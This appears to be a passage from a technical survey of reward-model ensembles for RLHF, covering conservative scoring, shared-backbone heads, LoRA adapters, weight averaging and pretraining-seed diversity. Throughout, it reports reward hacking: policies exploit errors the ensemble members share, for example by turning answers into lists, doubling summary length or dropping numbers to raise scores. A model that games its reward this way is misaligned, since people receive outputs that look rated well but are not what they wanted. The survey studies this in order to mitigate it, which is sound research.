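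The flips in Coste's experiment were also random, which favours ensembles. Random flips mainly add sampling variance, and averaging can reduce the part of the resulting error that differs between members. Averaging would not correct a consistent bias towards long answers. Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that averaging preserves an error that all members share, and that disagreement among them cannot reveal it.

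The gold score, used as the measure of true quality, came from another learned reward model. It may be unreliable for strange responses, which heavy optimization tends to produce. Coste and colleagues also used the gold score to choose the best KL penalty for each method in their main PPO comparison, but developers working with human annotators have no gold model to tune against. Choosing λ seems less of a problem, since most reasonable values worked well.

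### Later tests of conservative scoring

Coste's experiment collected all the preference labels before training the policy. In practice, developers often collect new labels on the policy's latest responses and train a new reward model. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested ensembles in this setting in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. They used the same gold model as Coste and also trained reward models for five epochs. They ran four rounds, each with new labels for 1,000 prompts and a policy trained for 6,000 PPO steps.

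Their ensemble consisted of the reward models from successive rounds, so its members had trained on different comparisons. Even so, averaging their scores did not clearly beat using the latest reward model alone. Training one new model on the labels from all rounds worked best. By the fourth round, this model had trained on four times as much data as any member of the ensemble.

Increasing the reward models from 70 to 160 million parameters helped the mean and the minimum more than the other methods, and both came close to the model trained on all the labels. Wolf and colleagues did not flip any labels, so their results don't show which approach handles noise better. But they do suggest that developers who can pool their data should do so before considering an ensemble.

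Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, had less success with conservative scoring. They trained a 7-billion-parameter policy against ensembles of four reward models, using either the minimum score or a variance penalty, and the policy still overoptimized in both cases. The reward models had between 774 million and 2.7 billion parameters and learned from 30,000 comparisons labelled by a gold model.

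They attribute this to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data, which all four members may overrate. To identify these responses, they trained a language model on the same data and looked for responses containing a token that it treated as impossible at that point. In comparisons with the original policy's responses, the reward model agreed with the gold model 75.9% of the time when the response had no such token, but only 58.1% of the time when it did. Responses with such tokens became more common as training went on.

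Dai and colleagues propose giving the lowest possible value to any token that the training data don't support and leaving other tokens' values unchanged. In their experiments, this prevented overoptimization and achieved higher gold scores than the ensembles. These results may not conflict with Coste's. Dai and colleagues list a KL penalty as a separate method, which suggests that their ensembles ran without one, and Coste and colleagues had also found that conservative rules alone did not eliminate overoptimization. Still, Dai and colleagues were testing their own method, and neither group compared it with an ensemble that used a well-chosen KL penalty under the same conditions.

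A penalty can also be too strong. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) describes a single reward model that estimates the uncertainty of each score. PPO then multiplies that uncertainty by an adjustable weight and subtracts it from the score. A weight of 10 reduced reward hacking and gave the best performance. With no penalty, the model behaved much like an ordinary reward model. With a weight of 50, the policy didn't explore or learn a stable strategy. These weights aren't directly comparable with Coste's, because the uncertainty comes from a different kind of model.

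Hahami and colleagues suggest setting λ to 1/(2β) by default, where β is the strength of the KL penalty. This avoids tuning λ separately, although they note that the two needn't be linked. With Coste's KL penalty of 0.01, λ would be 50, a hundred times the value that worked best in the best-of-n experiments. At that weight, response A would score 0 even though the ensemble members nearly agree on it, and it would rank below a mediocre response that all five members scored at exactly 0.2.

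Such a large weight also magnifies errors in the estimated variance. Hahami and colleagues calculate that a variance estimated from five normally distributed scores has a relative error of about 71%. Response A's penalty would then be 1.0 with an error of about 0.7, so the ranking of similar responses would depend largely on chance differences in how closely the five reward models agreed.

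## Ensembles built from heads, adapters and averaged weights

More reward models would give a more reliable estimate of the variance, but each one is another full network to train and run. In *UMM-RM*, Fu and Xue (2026) found that four reward models with 1.1 billion parameters each took about four hours in total to train, compared with one hour for a single model, and took 4.04 times as long to score a batch of responses. Researchers have therefore built ensembles whose members share most of their parameters, but the more the members share, the fewer ways their scores can differ.

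### Several heads on one backbone

The ensemble that takes the least compute is one backbone with several heads. The backbone processes each response once, and each head computes its own score from the same embedding. A linear head on a 2,048-number embedding has 2,048 weights, so ten heads have 20,480, about 0.001% of the parameters in a 2-billion-parameter network.

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024), in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, built a ten-head ensemble from Gemma-2B-IT. They first fine-tuned the whole network with a single head, which took 51 hours on four GPUs. They then froze the backbone, attached nine more heads and trained all ten for another 7 hours. Ten separate models would have taken about 510 hours and 90 gigabytes of disk space, while the shared version took 58 hours and 9.3 gigabytes. Unlike the backbone in Sun's experiments, this one was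 trained on the preference labels before it was frozen, so any wrong labels it memorized affect all ten heads.

Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, compared an ensemble of heads on a shared backbone with an ensemble of separate models. They put three linear heads on a 1.3-billion-parameter backbone and used the lowest score as the reward. A 6.7-billion-parameter model supplied the gold score. Over 15 epochs of PPO, the policy trained against a single reward model overoptimized, while the policy trained against the three heads reached a gold score similar to that of a policy trained against three separate models.

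Ahmed and colleagues trained the separate models for three epochs but the shared model for only one, so the comparison varied training length as well as architecture. Reward models often get worse after the first epoch, so the shorter training may have offset some of what the heads lost by sharing a backbone. Ahmed and colleagues also cite a less favourable result from 2022, in which Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving found that disagreement among heads on a shared backbone was only weakly related to the model's errors. They suggest that the results differ because Gleave and Irving studied summaries, while their own study used more open-ended questions.

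Taking the mean of linear heads adds nothing to what one linear head can express. If z is the embedding and w₁ to w₁₀ are the heads' weights, then

(w₁·z + … + w₁₀·z) / 10 = ((w₁ + … + w₁₀) / 10)·z

One head with the averaged weights gives exactly the same scores as the mean of the ten heads, so developers who want only the mean need only that head. The minimum and the variance require separate heads, and both are useful only if the heads disagree for a good reason.

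### Why heads trained on the same data become identical

Suppose the backbone is frozen, and let d be the difference between the embeddings of the preferred and the rejected response. A linear head with a penalty on large weights minimizes

average of −log σ(w·d) + (a/2)|w|²

where a sets the strength of the penalty. As a function of w, this loss is a bowl with a single lowest point. If two different heads both reached the minimum, the head halfway between them would have a lower loss still, which is a contradiction. Every head trained to convergence on the same comparisons therefore ends up with the same weights, whatever its random seed. The ten scores are then equal and their variance is zero, even for a response unlike anything in the training data.

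With plain gradient descent and a small enough step size η, the distance between two heads shrinks by at least a factor of 1 − ηa at each step. Training the backbone along with the heads does not prevent this convergence. At any moment all the heads receive the same embeddings and the same labels, and the loss is still bowl-shaped in each head's weights, so a small gradient step cannot move two heads further apart. (Their scores can still diverge if the embeddings grow longer.)

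The members of a fine-tuning-seed ensemble can differ because each is a complete network with its own backbone, and a deep network's loss has many minima. Heads that share a backbone need another source of difference. Researchers can stop training early, so that the heads keep some of their random starting weights. They can also pull each head towards its own random starting weights instead of towards zero, which gives it a random prior. Both methods keep the heads different mainly in directions where the comparisons carry little information. Disagreement between heads is therefore a sign of missing data, but a poor indicator of flipped labels, because every head has fitted the same flips.

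Resampling the comparisons is better suited to flipped labels. If each head trains on its own random sample, a flipped label affects only some of the heads, and the disagreement among heads approximates the sampling variance, but each head learns from fewer distinct comparisons.

### What disagreement among ten heads measures

Banerjee and colleagues trained all ten heads on the same data, without resampling, for half an epoch (2,060 steps). The learning rate started at 0.00001 and declined along a cosine curve. With the AdamW optimizer, a weight typically moves by no more than the learning rate at each step, which limits its total movement to about 0.01. The usual random starting weights for a head of this size are around 0.01 to 0.02 in magnitude. The penalty on large weights would have removed only about one part in 100,000 of the starting values. The nine added heads therefore probably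 disagree mostly because they started with different random weights and stayed close to them.

The measured disagreement fits this explanation. The table shows the average variance among the ten heads on four parts of RewardBench, where scores run from 1 to 20. The second column gives the variance in the preferred response's score, and the third gives the variance in the score gap between the two responses.

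| Dataset | Variance of the score | Variance of the gap | Gap as a share of score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 4.22 | 2.37 | 56% |
| Chat-Hard | 4.95 | 0.80 | 16% |
| Safety | 5.56 | 1.56 | 28% |
| Reasoning | 4.71 | 0.09 | 2% |

If each head made independent errors on the two responses, the gap between their scores would have about twice the variance of a single score. Its variance is far lower, so most of the disagreement between heads raises or lowers both scores together and doesn't affect which response ranks higher.

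If the heads differ by random amounts in every weight, the variance of the gap is proportional to the squared distance between the two embeddings, so it measures how differently the backbone represents the two responses. Correct and incorrect solutions to a reasoning problem can share nearly all their text, which may be why the heads agree so closely on Reasoning. In that case, their agreement would mean that they barely distinguish the solutions, and a variance penalty would not flag mistakes.

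### Heads trained on different comparisons

*Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (Yan, Lou and colleagues, 2024) put five heads on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and randomly assigned each training example to one of them. A randomly flipped label in this stage therefore affects one head directly. But the model had first been trained as an ordinary single-head reward model, so label errors from that earlier stage could still reach all five heads through the backbone.

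Each head outputs a mean and a standard deviation and draws its score from the normal distribution they define, which is why Yan and colleagues call the heads Bayesian. If the outputs are linear functions of Llama's 4,096-number embedding, the five heads have 40,960 weights in total. The reward model used only 2 of the 24 GPUs for policy training, while the policy and the network that estimates its future reward used 10 each.

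For each response, Yan and colleagues treat the head with the smallest standard deviation as the most confident. They train the heads with squared error, which makes this interpretation questionable. If a head draws a score from a distribution with mean m and standard deviation s, and the target is y, the expected squared error is

(m − y)² + s²

Training therefore pushes s towards zero on every example, even where annotators disagree. A small s may mean that a head has trained on similar responses, but the labels for those responses could still be inconsistent.

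The reward used in policy training combined the most confident head's score with the lowest of the five heads' scores. Compared with using the most confident head alone, giving it a weight of 0.4 raised average accuracy on 16 benchmarks by 2.42% after 800 steps, and a weight of 0.6 raised it by 2.03%. After 200 steps, the gains were 0.99% and 1.40%. The benchmarks include school-level mathematics and general knowledge, so these results mainly show that the policy kept more of its abilities, and they don't measure how well it satisfied the people whose preferences it trained on.

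Yan and colleagues argue that the minimum is safer because it narrows the range of rewards. As an extreme test, they replaced the heads' scores with random draws from a standard normal distribution. Random rewards damaged the policy most, a constant reward damaged it least, and the minimum of five random rewards fell in between. But by this argument the mean should be even safer, since the mean of five such draws has a standard deviation of 0.45, compared with 0.67 for the minimum. With real reward models, the mean did worse than the minimum and led to a decline late in training, so the minimum must also help for some other reason. That reason is probably the one given for Coste's ensembles, that a single head's inflated score can raise the mean but not the minimum.

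### Letting the variance limit the policy

Researchers have also used the heads' variance to control how far the policy moves. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, multiply the KL penalty by the variance of each response's score:

reward = r(response) − σ² log(π(response) / π₀(response))

Here r is the mean score of the ten Gemma heads and σ² is their variance. The policy can move freely towards responses on which the heads agree, but is penalised more for moving towards those on which they disagree.

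They trained 80 GPT-2 policies with this penalty and 80 with the ordinary one, then scored them all with a larger reward model. The share of policies that did worse than the original GPT-2 fell from 29% to 5%. The average score was 0.34 with the new penalty and 0.31 without it, a difference that is not statistically significant, but the variance in scores between policies fell from 0.076 to 0.012. If the scores were normally distributed, both sets of figures imply that the original GPT-2 scored about 0.16, so the narrower spread accounts for nearly all of the reduction in risk. Variance-aware training also reduced the risk in six further tests, but their uncertainty estimates came from score ranges given by prompted language models, not from an ensemble.

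The new penalty was also stronger overall. The ordinary runs effectively set σ² to 1, but the heads' variance averaged 4.22 on the Chat prompts. The policies trained on prompts from the same sources. Much of that variance is shared by all responses to the same prompt, so the method may have worked largely as a KL penalty about four times as strong. A run with an ordinary penalty of that strength would have shown how much the variance itself contributed.

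The revised version of the 2024 paper limits this problem by comparing methods at the same maximum distance from the original policy. It leaves the KL penalty as it is and divides the reward by the variance instead:

reward = (r − c) / σ²

where c is an average reward in which more certain scores count for more. Banerjee and colleagues prove that, for small policy changes, the best way to reduce the risk of ending up worse than the original policy is to weight changes by the uncertainty of the reward. The proof assumes that reward errors are normally distributed around the true value, which rules out an error shared by all the heads.

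For these tests they trained a second ensemble, with 20 heads on a fully fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B. One head supplied the reward and the other 19 supplied the variance. The heads were weak. On held-out comparisons they averaged 58.6% accuracy and a log loss of 0.680, barely below the 0.693 that comes from guessing.

The most controlled test limited the policy to 16 existing responses for each of 512 prompts, which made it possible to calculate the best small change to the policy exactly. When the original policy gave all 16 responses equal probability, using the plain reward made the policy worse in 29.2% of cases, and dividing by the variance lowered this to 23.5%. When the most likely response was 20 times as probable as the least likely, the figures were 31.8% and 27.3%. Coste's variance penalty, with λ = 0.1, gave 31.0% in the equal-probability case, slightly worse than the plain reward,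 and 30.8% in the other, slightly better.

The differences were much larger with PPO. At the loosest limit on policy movement, plain rewards made Qwen2.5-7B worse than its starting point 64.3% of the time, the variance penalty 62.3%, and division by the variance 4.7%. For the smaller Pythia-1.4B, the figures were 37.8%, 37.2% and 24.7%. With division by the variance, Qwen's risk of getting worse hardly changed as the limit loosened, possibly because those policies never moved far enough to reach the limit. A policy can also have a low risk of getting worse while improving very little.

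Simulations in the same paper show how many members such a method needs. Each simulated reward had its own variance, and the largest was 50 times the smallest. The middle column gives √(2/(m − 1)), the typical relative error of a variance estimated from the normally distributed scores of m members.

| Members used to estimate the variance | Relative error of the estimate | Risk of a worse policy |
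|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 5.2% |
| 5 | 71% | 2.3% |
| 10 | 47% | 1.3% |
| 20 | 32% | 1.0% |
| True variance known | 0% | 0.8% |
| Variance ignored | – | 3.4% |

With three members, using the variance was worse than ignoring it. Three scores can fall close together by chance, and dividing by their tiny variance gives that response a very large weight. When every response had the same variance, the method had no effect. Heads take little compute, so using 20 members is practical. But the simulated errors were independent and centred on the true reward, whereas adding heads to one backbone only gives a more precise measure of how much those heads differ.

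### Ensembles of LoRA adapters

LoRA adapters let ensemble members differ more than separate heads do, because each adapter changes the embedding itself. In the 32-layer model used earlier to illustrate LoRA's memorization limit, a rank-8 adapter has 8.4 million parameters. Five adapters therefore have 42 million, which is a thousand times as many as Yan's five heads would have but far fewer than five copies of the whole network.

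The single-optimum argument doesn't apply to adapters, because the correction to each matrix is the product BA and the loss is not convex in B and A together. Adapters with different random seeds can therefore reach different solutions on the same data. *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (Zhai and others, 2023) also adds a term to the training objective that rewards differences between the adapters.

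Adapters save training memory and storage but not much scoring time. Heads on a shared backbone need only one pass through the network for each response, while five adapters need five passes because each produces a different embedding.

The extra passes seem to help. According to Fu and Xue, *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble* found LoRA ensembles more effective than linear-head ensembles against reward hacking. We would expect this if heads are limited by the features they share, since different adapters may learn to draw different distinctions. But an adapter can also memorize more wrong labels than a head can, so the advantage may depend on how long the members train.

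### Averaging weights instead of scores

WARM, from Ramé and colleagues, avoids the extra computation of scoring with several models. It fine-tunes several complete reward models from the same pretrained network, averages each weight across them, and keeps only the resulting model. Training still takes as much computation as it does for an ordinary ensemble. Averaging works because networks fine-tuned from the same starting point tend to stay close enough together, whereas averaging the weights of unrelated networks would usually produce a useless model.

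For linear heads on a frozen backbone, averaging weights gives the same result as averaging scores. For complete networks, the results differ. Ramé and colleagues flipped 25% of the training labels and compared a weight average with a score average of the same models. The weight average reproduced fewer of the wrong labels, yet it predicted preferences about as well on new data and better on data unlike the training set.

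Their explanation is that weight averaging keeps the features that recur across training runs and suppresses those that appear in only one. A simple two-layer model shows why. Each feature affects the score through the product of two weights, one in the backbone that detects the feature and one in the head that turns it into reward. Suppose six such models memorize the same wrong label, each through a different feature. For each of these features, both weights are 1 in the model that uses it and 0 in the other five.

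- In the score average, each of the six features contributes 1/6. The contributions add up to 1, so the average reproduces the wrong label in full.
- In the weight average, both weights for each feature shrink to 1/6, so each feature contributes 1/36. The six contributions add up to only 1/6.

A useful feature that all six models learn in the same way has both weights equal to 1 in every model, so both kinds of averaging preserve it fully. If a share p of the models learns a feature, score averaging keeps a fraction p of its effect and weight averaging keeps p².

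Weight averaging, unlike score averaging, might therefore have weakened the effect of flipped labels that all five of Coste's reward models memorized. Averaging heads on a frozen backbone does not have this benefit, because every member has the same backbone weights and only the head weights shrink. Weight averaging also doesn't help if every model fits a wrong label through the same feature, as might happen if annotators consistently favoured longer answers.

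Ramé and colleagues report that, in a summarization task, a policy trained against a weight-averaged reward model won 79.4% of comparisons with a policy trained against a single reward model. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (Gemma Team, 2025) lists weight-averaged reward models trained on human feedback among the sources of reward Google has since used to post-train Gemma 3, a released model, along with automatic checks of code and mathematics.

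### Merging experts inside one reward model

Fu and Xue avoid training several complete models by applying weight averaging to parts of a single model. They copy the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, to make eight experts. During training, one shared expert handles every token with a weight of 0.75, and a router selects two, four or six of the other seven to supply the remaining 0.25. Afterwards they average the eight experts into one layer. Training took about two hours, half the time needed for four separate models, and the merged model scored responses as fast as an ordinary one.

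In the merge, the shared expert keeps its weight of 0.75, which leaves about 0.036 for each of the seven routed experts. Merging therefore almost erases a label error that one routed expert memorized, but largely preserves one that the shared expert memorized. Fu and Xue use a final calibration stage to adjust the routed experts' weights on 1,000 comparisons from the training set. This probably made little difference, because a typical optimizer would change those weights by only a few percent in at most 200 steps at a learning rate of 0.0001.

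They tested the method on AlpacaFarm without flipping any labels. Policies trained against the merged model reached higher gold scores than those trained against a single reward model. With four or six active experts, they also generally did better than policies trained against Coste-style ensembles or a three-model version of WARM. The gold scores still declined after their peak. When GPT-4.1 nano compared the final responses with those from a four-model mean ensemble, the six-expert version won 22.0% of comparisons and lost 17.6%, with the rest tied. The four-expert version won 11.8% and lost 17.1%.

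Some of the accuracy results suggest a problem with the baselines. An ordinary reward model built from Qwen2.5-0.5B correctly predicted 38.6% of the preferences on harmlessness, and one built from TinyLlama predicted 44.6% of those on helpfulness. Guessing would give 50%, with a standard error of 2.2 points on 500 test pairs. A large improvement over these baselines is therefore weak evidence that the merge itself helps.

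The gold model is also not fully independent of the reward models it was meant to check, because Fu and Xue trained it on the same preference data. If they all learned the same labelling errors, a policy that exploited those errors could raise its gold score too.

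## Twenty-five reward models and the errors they share

Reward models that share no weights can still make the same mistakes, because developers usually fine-tune them from the same pretrained network. Gleave and Irving (2022) suspected this in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* after finding that disagreement within an ensemble was a poor guide to which comparisons people should label.

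### Disagreement as a guide to error

Their reward models judged summaries of Reddit posts. For each ensemble member, they copied the same pretrained network with 417 million parameters, gave the copy a new random output layer, and fine-tuned all of its weights on a random half of the comparisons, so each member had its own backbone.

To choose which comparisons to label, a program then repeatedly drew 16 at random and requested the human label for the one on which the ensemble's members disagreed most. After 4,096 labels, the reward models were no more accurate than models trained on comparisons chosen at random. Choosing the comparisons with predicted probabilities closest to one half didn't help either. Gleave and Irving suggest that people's labels on such close pairs are highly random, so the model learns little from each one.

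To check whether the disagreement itself was the problem, Gleave and Irving needed comparisons with known answers. They trained one reward model on all the human labels, drew new labels at random from its predicted probabilities, and trained ensembles on the new labels. The rank correlation between the members' disagreement and the ensemble's error was about 0.25 with 3 members and 0.36 with 42, the highest correlation they found.

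A correlation of 0.36 is better than it looks, because even a perfect estimate of uncertainty gives only the typical size of an error, not the actual error on one comparison. If errors are normally distributed and their true variances typically differ by a factor of two to three between comparisons, such an estimate would have a rank correlation below 0.5. The failure to beat random selection is stronger evidence that the disagreement had little practical value, at least for summaries.

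Gleave and Irving suspected that the ensemble members were too alike because they were all fine-tuned from one pretrained model. Fine-tuning needs few labels because it stays close to what the network has already learned, but this also limits how much the members can differ. They recommended pretraining several language models separately but didn't test this.

### Five pretraining runs, each fine-tuned five times

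In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) ran the test. They pretrained T5, a text-processing network from Google, five times at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). The five runs differed only in their random seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of web text. For each task, they then fine-tuned every network five times with different seeds, producing 25 reward models per task and size.

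A fine-tuning-seed ensemble, the kind Coste and colleagues used, consists of five models from one pretraining run, while a pretraining-seed ensemble consists of one model from each of five runs.

Two of the tasks used human preference labels. People compared summaries of Reddit posts in TL;DR and an assistant's replies in Helpfulness. The third task, XSum/NLI, was to write news summaries consistent with the article. Its reward models learned from labels on whether one text follows from another, not from comparisons between responses.

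### Giving the scores a common zero

The Bradley-Terry loss doesn't determine each member's zero point, which can shift from prompt to prompt, so rescaling each model once doesn't correct for these shifts. They can change which response an ensemble selects, as an invented example with three members shows.

| | A | B | A, constants added | B, constants added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 (adds 2) | 0.8 | 0.2 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
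| Member 2 (subtracts 2) | 0.7 | 0.3 | −1.3 | −1.7 |
| Member 3 (no change) | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Mean | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| Median | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Minimum | 0.4 | 0.2 | −1.3 | −1.7 |

No member's ranking has changed, but the median now favours B because it is member 3's score for both responses. The minimum is now just member 2's score. The mean still ranks the responses correctly because the constants shift both means by the same amount.

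Eisenstein and colleagues fix the constant by adding a small penalty to the loss:

loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)) + η(r(preferred) + r(rejected))²

with η = 0.01. (In the paper, the penalty has a plus sign in an objective that training maximizes, which must be a slip, since it would push the scores away from zero.) Adding a constant C to both scores leaves the first term unchanged but adds 2C to the sum in the second. For a gap of 1, the penalty is therefore smallest when the scores are 0.5 and −0.5. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for comparing ways to estimate a reward model's uncertainty, uses the same kind of penalty. The XSum/NLI models don't need it, because they learn from labels on single examples.

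### Similar accuracy, different choices

The 25 models for each task were almost equally accurate on held-out data. At the largest size, accuracy averaged 71.4% on TL;DR (standard deviation 0.8 points) and 69.2% on Helpfulness (standard deviation 0.6 points). A developer looking at these figures would have no reason to prefer one model to another.

The models diverged once Eisenstein and colleagues used them to select responses. They took each model's highest-scoring summary out of 64 and scored it with the other models. The table shows the average gain in score over a single random summary.

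| Size of reward model | Gain according to the model that chose | According to models with the same pretraining seed | According to models with other pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 1.39 | 1.32 | 1.11 |
| 770 million | 2.12 | 1.96 | 1.56 |
| 3 billion | 2.21 | 1.96 | 1.68 |

At the largest size, 89% of the gain remained when measured by models with the same pretraining seed, but only 76% when measured by models with other pretraining seeds. About 13% of the apparent gain therefore came from preferences shared by models fine-tuned from the same pretraining run, which an ensemble that varies only the fine-tuning seed is unlikely to detect. The 76% still includes errors common to all 25 models.

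Eisenstein and colleagues call this underspecification, meaning that the training data don't determine how a model behaves on unfamiliar inputs, so models that do equally well on familiar inputs can differ on unfamiliar ones. Pairs of the largest models chose the same summary out of 64 in 43% of cases if they shared a pretraining seed and in 26% if they didn't. For the smallest models, the figures were 59% and 30%. Changing the fine-tuning seed therefore made more difference in larger models, which may help explain why Coste's ensembles gained more from larger members.

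As PPO training progressed on TL;DR, the reward models' rankings of the policy's summaries diverged further, especially when the KL penalty was weak and the models had different pretraining seeds.

### How much the ensembles helped

To measure quality, Eisenstein and colleagues fine-tuned an even larger T5 model on the same preference data. The table shows how often this model preferred the selected response to one from the original policy. Each ensemble averaged the scores of its five members and selected from 64 responses on TL;DR and 32 on Helpfulness.

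| Task and size | Single model | Fine-tuning-seed ensemble | Pretraining-seed ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, 220 million | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
| TL;DR, 770 million | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
| TL;DR, 3 billion | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Helpfulness, 220 million | 72.7% | 74.1% | 75.2% |
| Helpfulness, 770 million | 75.9% | 77.6% | 79.2% |
| Helpfulness, 3 billion | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% |

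On TL;DR at the largest size, the fine-tuning-seed ensemble reduced the share of losses from 14.7% to 12.7%, and the pretraining-seed ensemble to 10%. Using different pretraining seeds therefore more than doubled the benefit of having five models, which supports Gleave and Irving's suspicion.

A single larger model can do as well as an ensemble or better, though. Five models of 770 million parameters, 3.9 billion in total, did about as well as one 3-billion-parameter model on TL;DR and slightly better on Helpfulness. Five of the smallest models have more parameters than one of the middle size but did much worse on TL;DR. Pretraining five networks also takes far more computation than fine-tuning one network five times, although Eisenstein and colleagues have published their pretrained networks for others to use.

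Conservative rules for combining the ensemble's scores added little. With the largest pretraining-seed ensemble on TL;DR, the win rate was 90.0% using the mean, 89.5% using the mean minus the standard deviation, 88.9% using the median and 88.3% using the minimum. The minimum and the mean minus the standard deviation slightly beat the mean only with the smallest models on TL;DR.

The larger T5 model could share errors with the reward models it was checking, because it was trained on the same labels. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore had PaLM 2, a Google language model not trained on those labels, judge the results for the largest reward models. PaLM 2 also rated the ensembles' selections above those of single models. The advantage of pretraining seeds over fine-tuning seeds was statistically significant on TL;DR but not on Helpfulness.

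Pretraining seeds made the most difference when PPO optimized strongly against small reward models. The next table shows the average score from the larger T5 model for Helpfulness policies trained against reward models with 220 million parameters.

| KL penalty | Single model | Fine-tuning-seed ensemble, mean | Pretraining-seed ensemble, mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
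| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

The pretraining-seed ensemble allowed a weaker penalty and a higher score, but it also overoptimized at a penalty of 0.025. With the largest reward models on TL;DR and the weakest penalty, the two kinds of ensemble scored almost the same, 2.37 and 2.36, while single models reached 1.73. PaLM 2's judgements showed more overoptimization in policy training than the T5 scores did, as we would expect if the T5 judge shared some of the reward models' errors.

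### What the ensembles still rewarded

Eisenstein and colleagues then looked at what the trained policies wrote. They used pretraining-seed ensembles of 770-million-parameter reward models, averaged the models' scores, and found five changes in style that the ensembles did not prevent.

On the Helpfulness task, about half the policy's answers were lists. Only about 8% of responses in the preference data were lists, and they were about equally common among preferred and rejected responses. On TL;DR, summaries doubled in length and copied passages twice as long from the original post. The preferred summaries in the training data were only slightly longer than the rejected ones. On XSum/NLI, summaries became shorter and left out numbers.

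Eisenstein and colleagues attribute all five changes to errors that every member shared. The evidence is stronger for the missing numbers than for the lists. Every policy trained against a single member of the XSum/NLI ensemble dropped numbers, but only three of the five Helpfulness policies produced lists about as often as the ensemble's policy. The reward models used to train the other two may have favoured lists less, in which case combining the members' scores more conservatively than by taking their mean might have limited the lists.

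These failures probably have different causes. The labels slightly favoured longer summaries, and optimization greatly exaggerated that preference. The labels didn't favour lists themselves, so the reward models may have learned to reward something that often accompanies lists, such as an organized answer. Leaving out numbers can raise the factuality reward, because a summary with fewer specific claims has fewer that can be wrong. Perfect labels wouldn't prevent this, since the factuality reward omits part of what people want from a summary.

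*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that current reward models still favour longer responses independently of quality, and show other biases, such as favouring agreement with the user.

### Why agreement far from the data means little

Ensemble members can agree on an unusual response because they all extend the same trend. Suppose five reward models learn that longer summaries are slightly better and add 0.09, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.11 points for each standard deviation of extra length. The training data contain few summaries more than two standard deviations above the average length, so nothing in them shows that a very long summary is bad.

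The five models would add between 0.9 and 1.1 points to the score of a summary ten standard deviations longer than average. The mean addition is 1.0, the minimum is 0.9 and the variance is only 0.004. All three of Coste's scoring rules would therefore score this summary above an otherwise identical one of normal length, and a policy trained to maximize any of those scores would be rewarded for producing it.

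Ensemble members disagree most on pairs near the boundary between better and worse, where small differences in their weights change the prediction. Eisenstein and colleagues cite earlier work showing that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near this boundary but underestimate it far from the training data. They recommend methods whose uncertainty estimates grow with distance from the data, which five models can't provide if their predictions vary little far from it. Dai's check for tokens that the training data don't support is one attempt to measure this distance.

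### Shared representations and shared labels

Coste and colleagues reported that conservative ensembles with a small KL penalty prevented overoptimization altogether. They used the same gold reward model to produce the labels and to score the results. If the gold model scored long answers higher, an ensemble that did the same counted as correct. Their experiment could therefore detect memorized label flips and poor approximations of the gold model, but not biases in the gold model itself. The later study made such biases visible by using human labels and inspecting the responses directly.

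The two groups also trained their policies differently. Coste and colleagues tracked the gold score during training, whereas Eisenstein and colleagues trained a separate policy close to convergence for each KL penalty. Eisenstein and colleagues argue that a policy examined partway through training may not have found the highest reward available at that KL divergence, which could make overoptimization look milder than it would after longer training.

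The 25-model experiment doesn't show how ensembles cope with different amounts of label noise, because Eisenstein and colleagues flipped no labels and trained all the reward models for a task on the same dataset. They also kept the checkpoint that did best on validation data, which should have limited the memorization of individual wrong labels. The advantage of pretraining-seed ensembles shows that some shared errors come from the pretrained network, since errors learned from the labels would affect both kinds of ensemble.

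Repeating the design at several flip rates would show whether separate pretraining also protects against wrong labels. Giving each member labels from different annotators would show how much of the remaining agreement comes from the labels. Even with different pretraining seeds, the five networks had a lot in common, because they had the same architecture and learned from samples of the same web text.

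### Members from different model families

Using pretrained networks from different developers should make ensemble members more diverse than changing the random seed. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) compared ten leading reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They had the models score every possible one-token answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama models gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement and freedom, and the Gemma models to words about love and relationships.

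The original language models showed the same difference before any reward training. Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from both families on identical preference data, and the difference persisted. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found another inherited bias. Reward models rate text from their own base model's family slightly higher than other reward models do, regardless of which preference data they trained on. An ensemble from several families would dilute both biases, but averaging one family's preference for freedom with another's preference for love doesn't tell us which answer people would choose.

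Preference training can also make different model families more alike. *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (2025) measured how often a model prefers one prefix to another when the response stays the same. The base models started with different patterns of preference, but these became similar after the models were trained on preference data. An ensemble that mixes families would therefore still share this bias. Perhaps differences inherited from the base models survive mainly where the preference data contain little relevant evidence, as may be the case for one-word questions about values.

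*RewardUQ* found that model size and initialization mattered most for accuracy and calibration, and it recommends starting from a model already tuned for reward modelling. However, starting every member from the same tuned model may make the ensemble less diverse.

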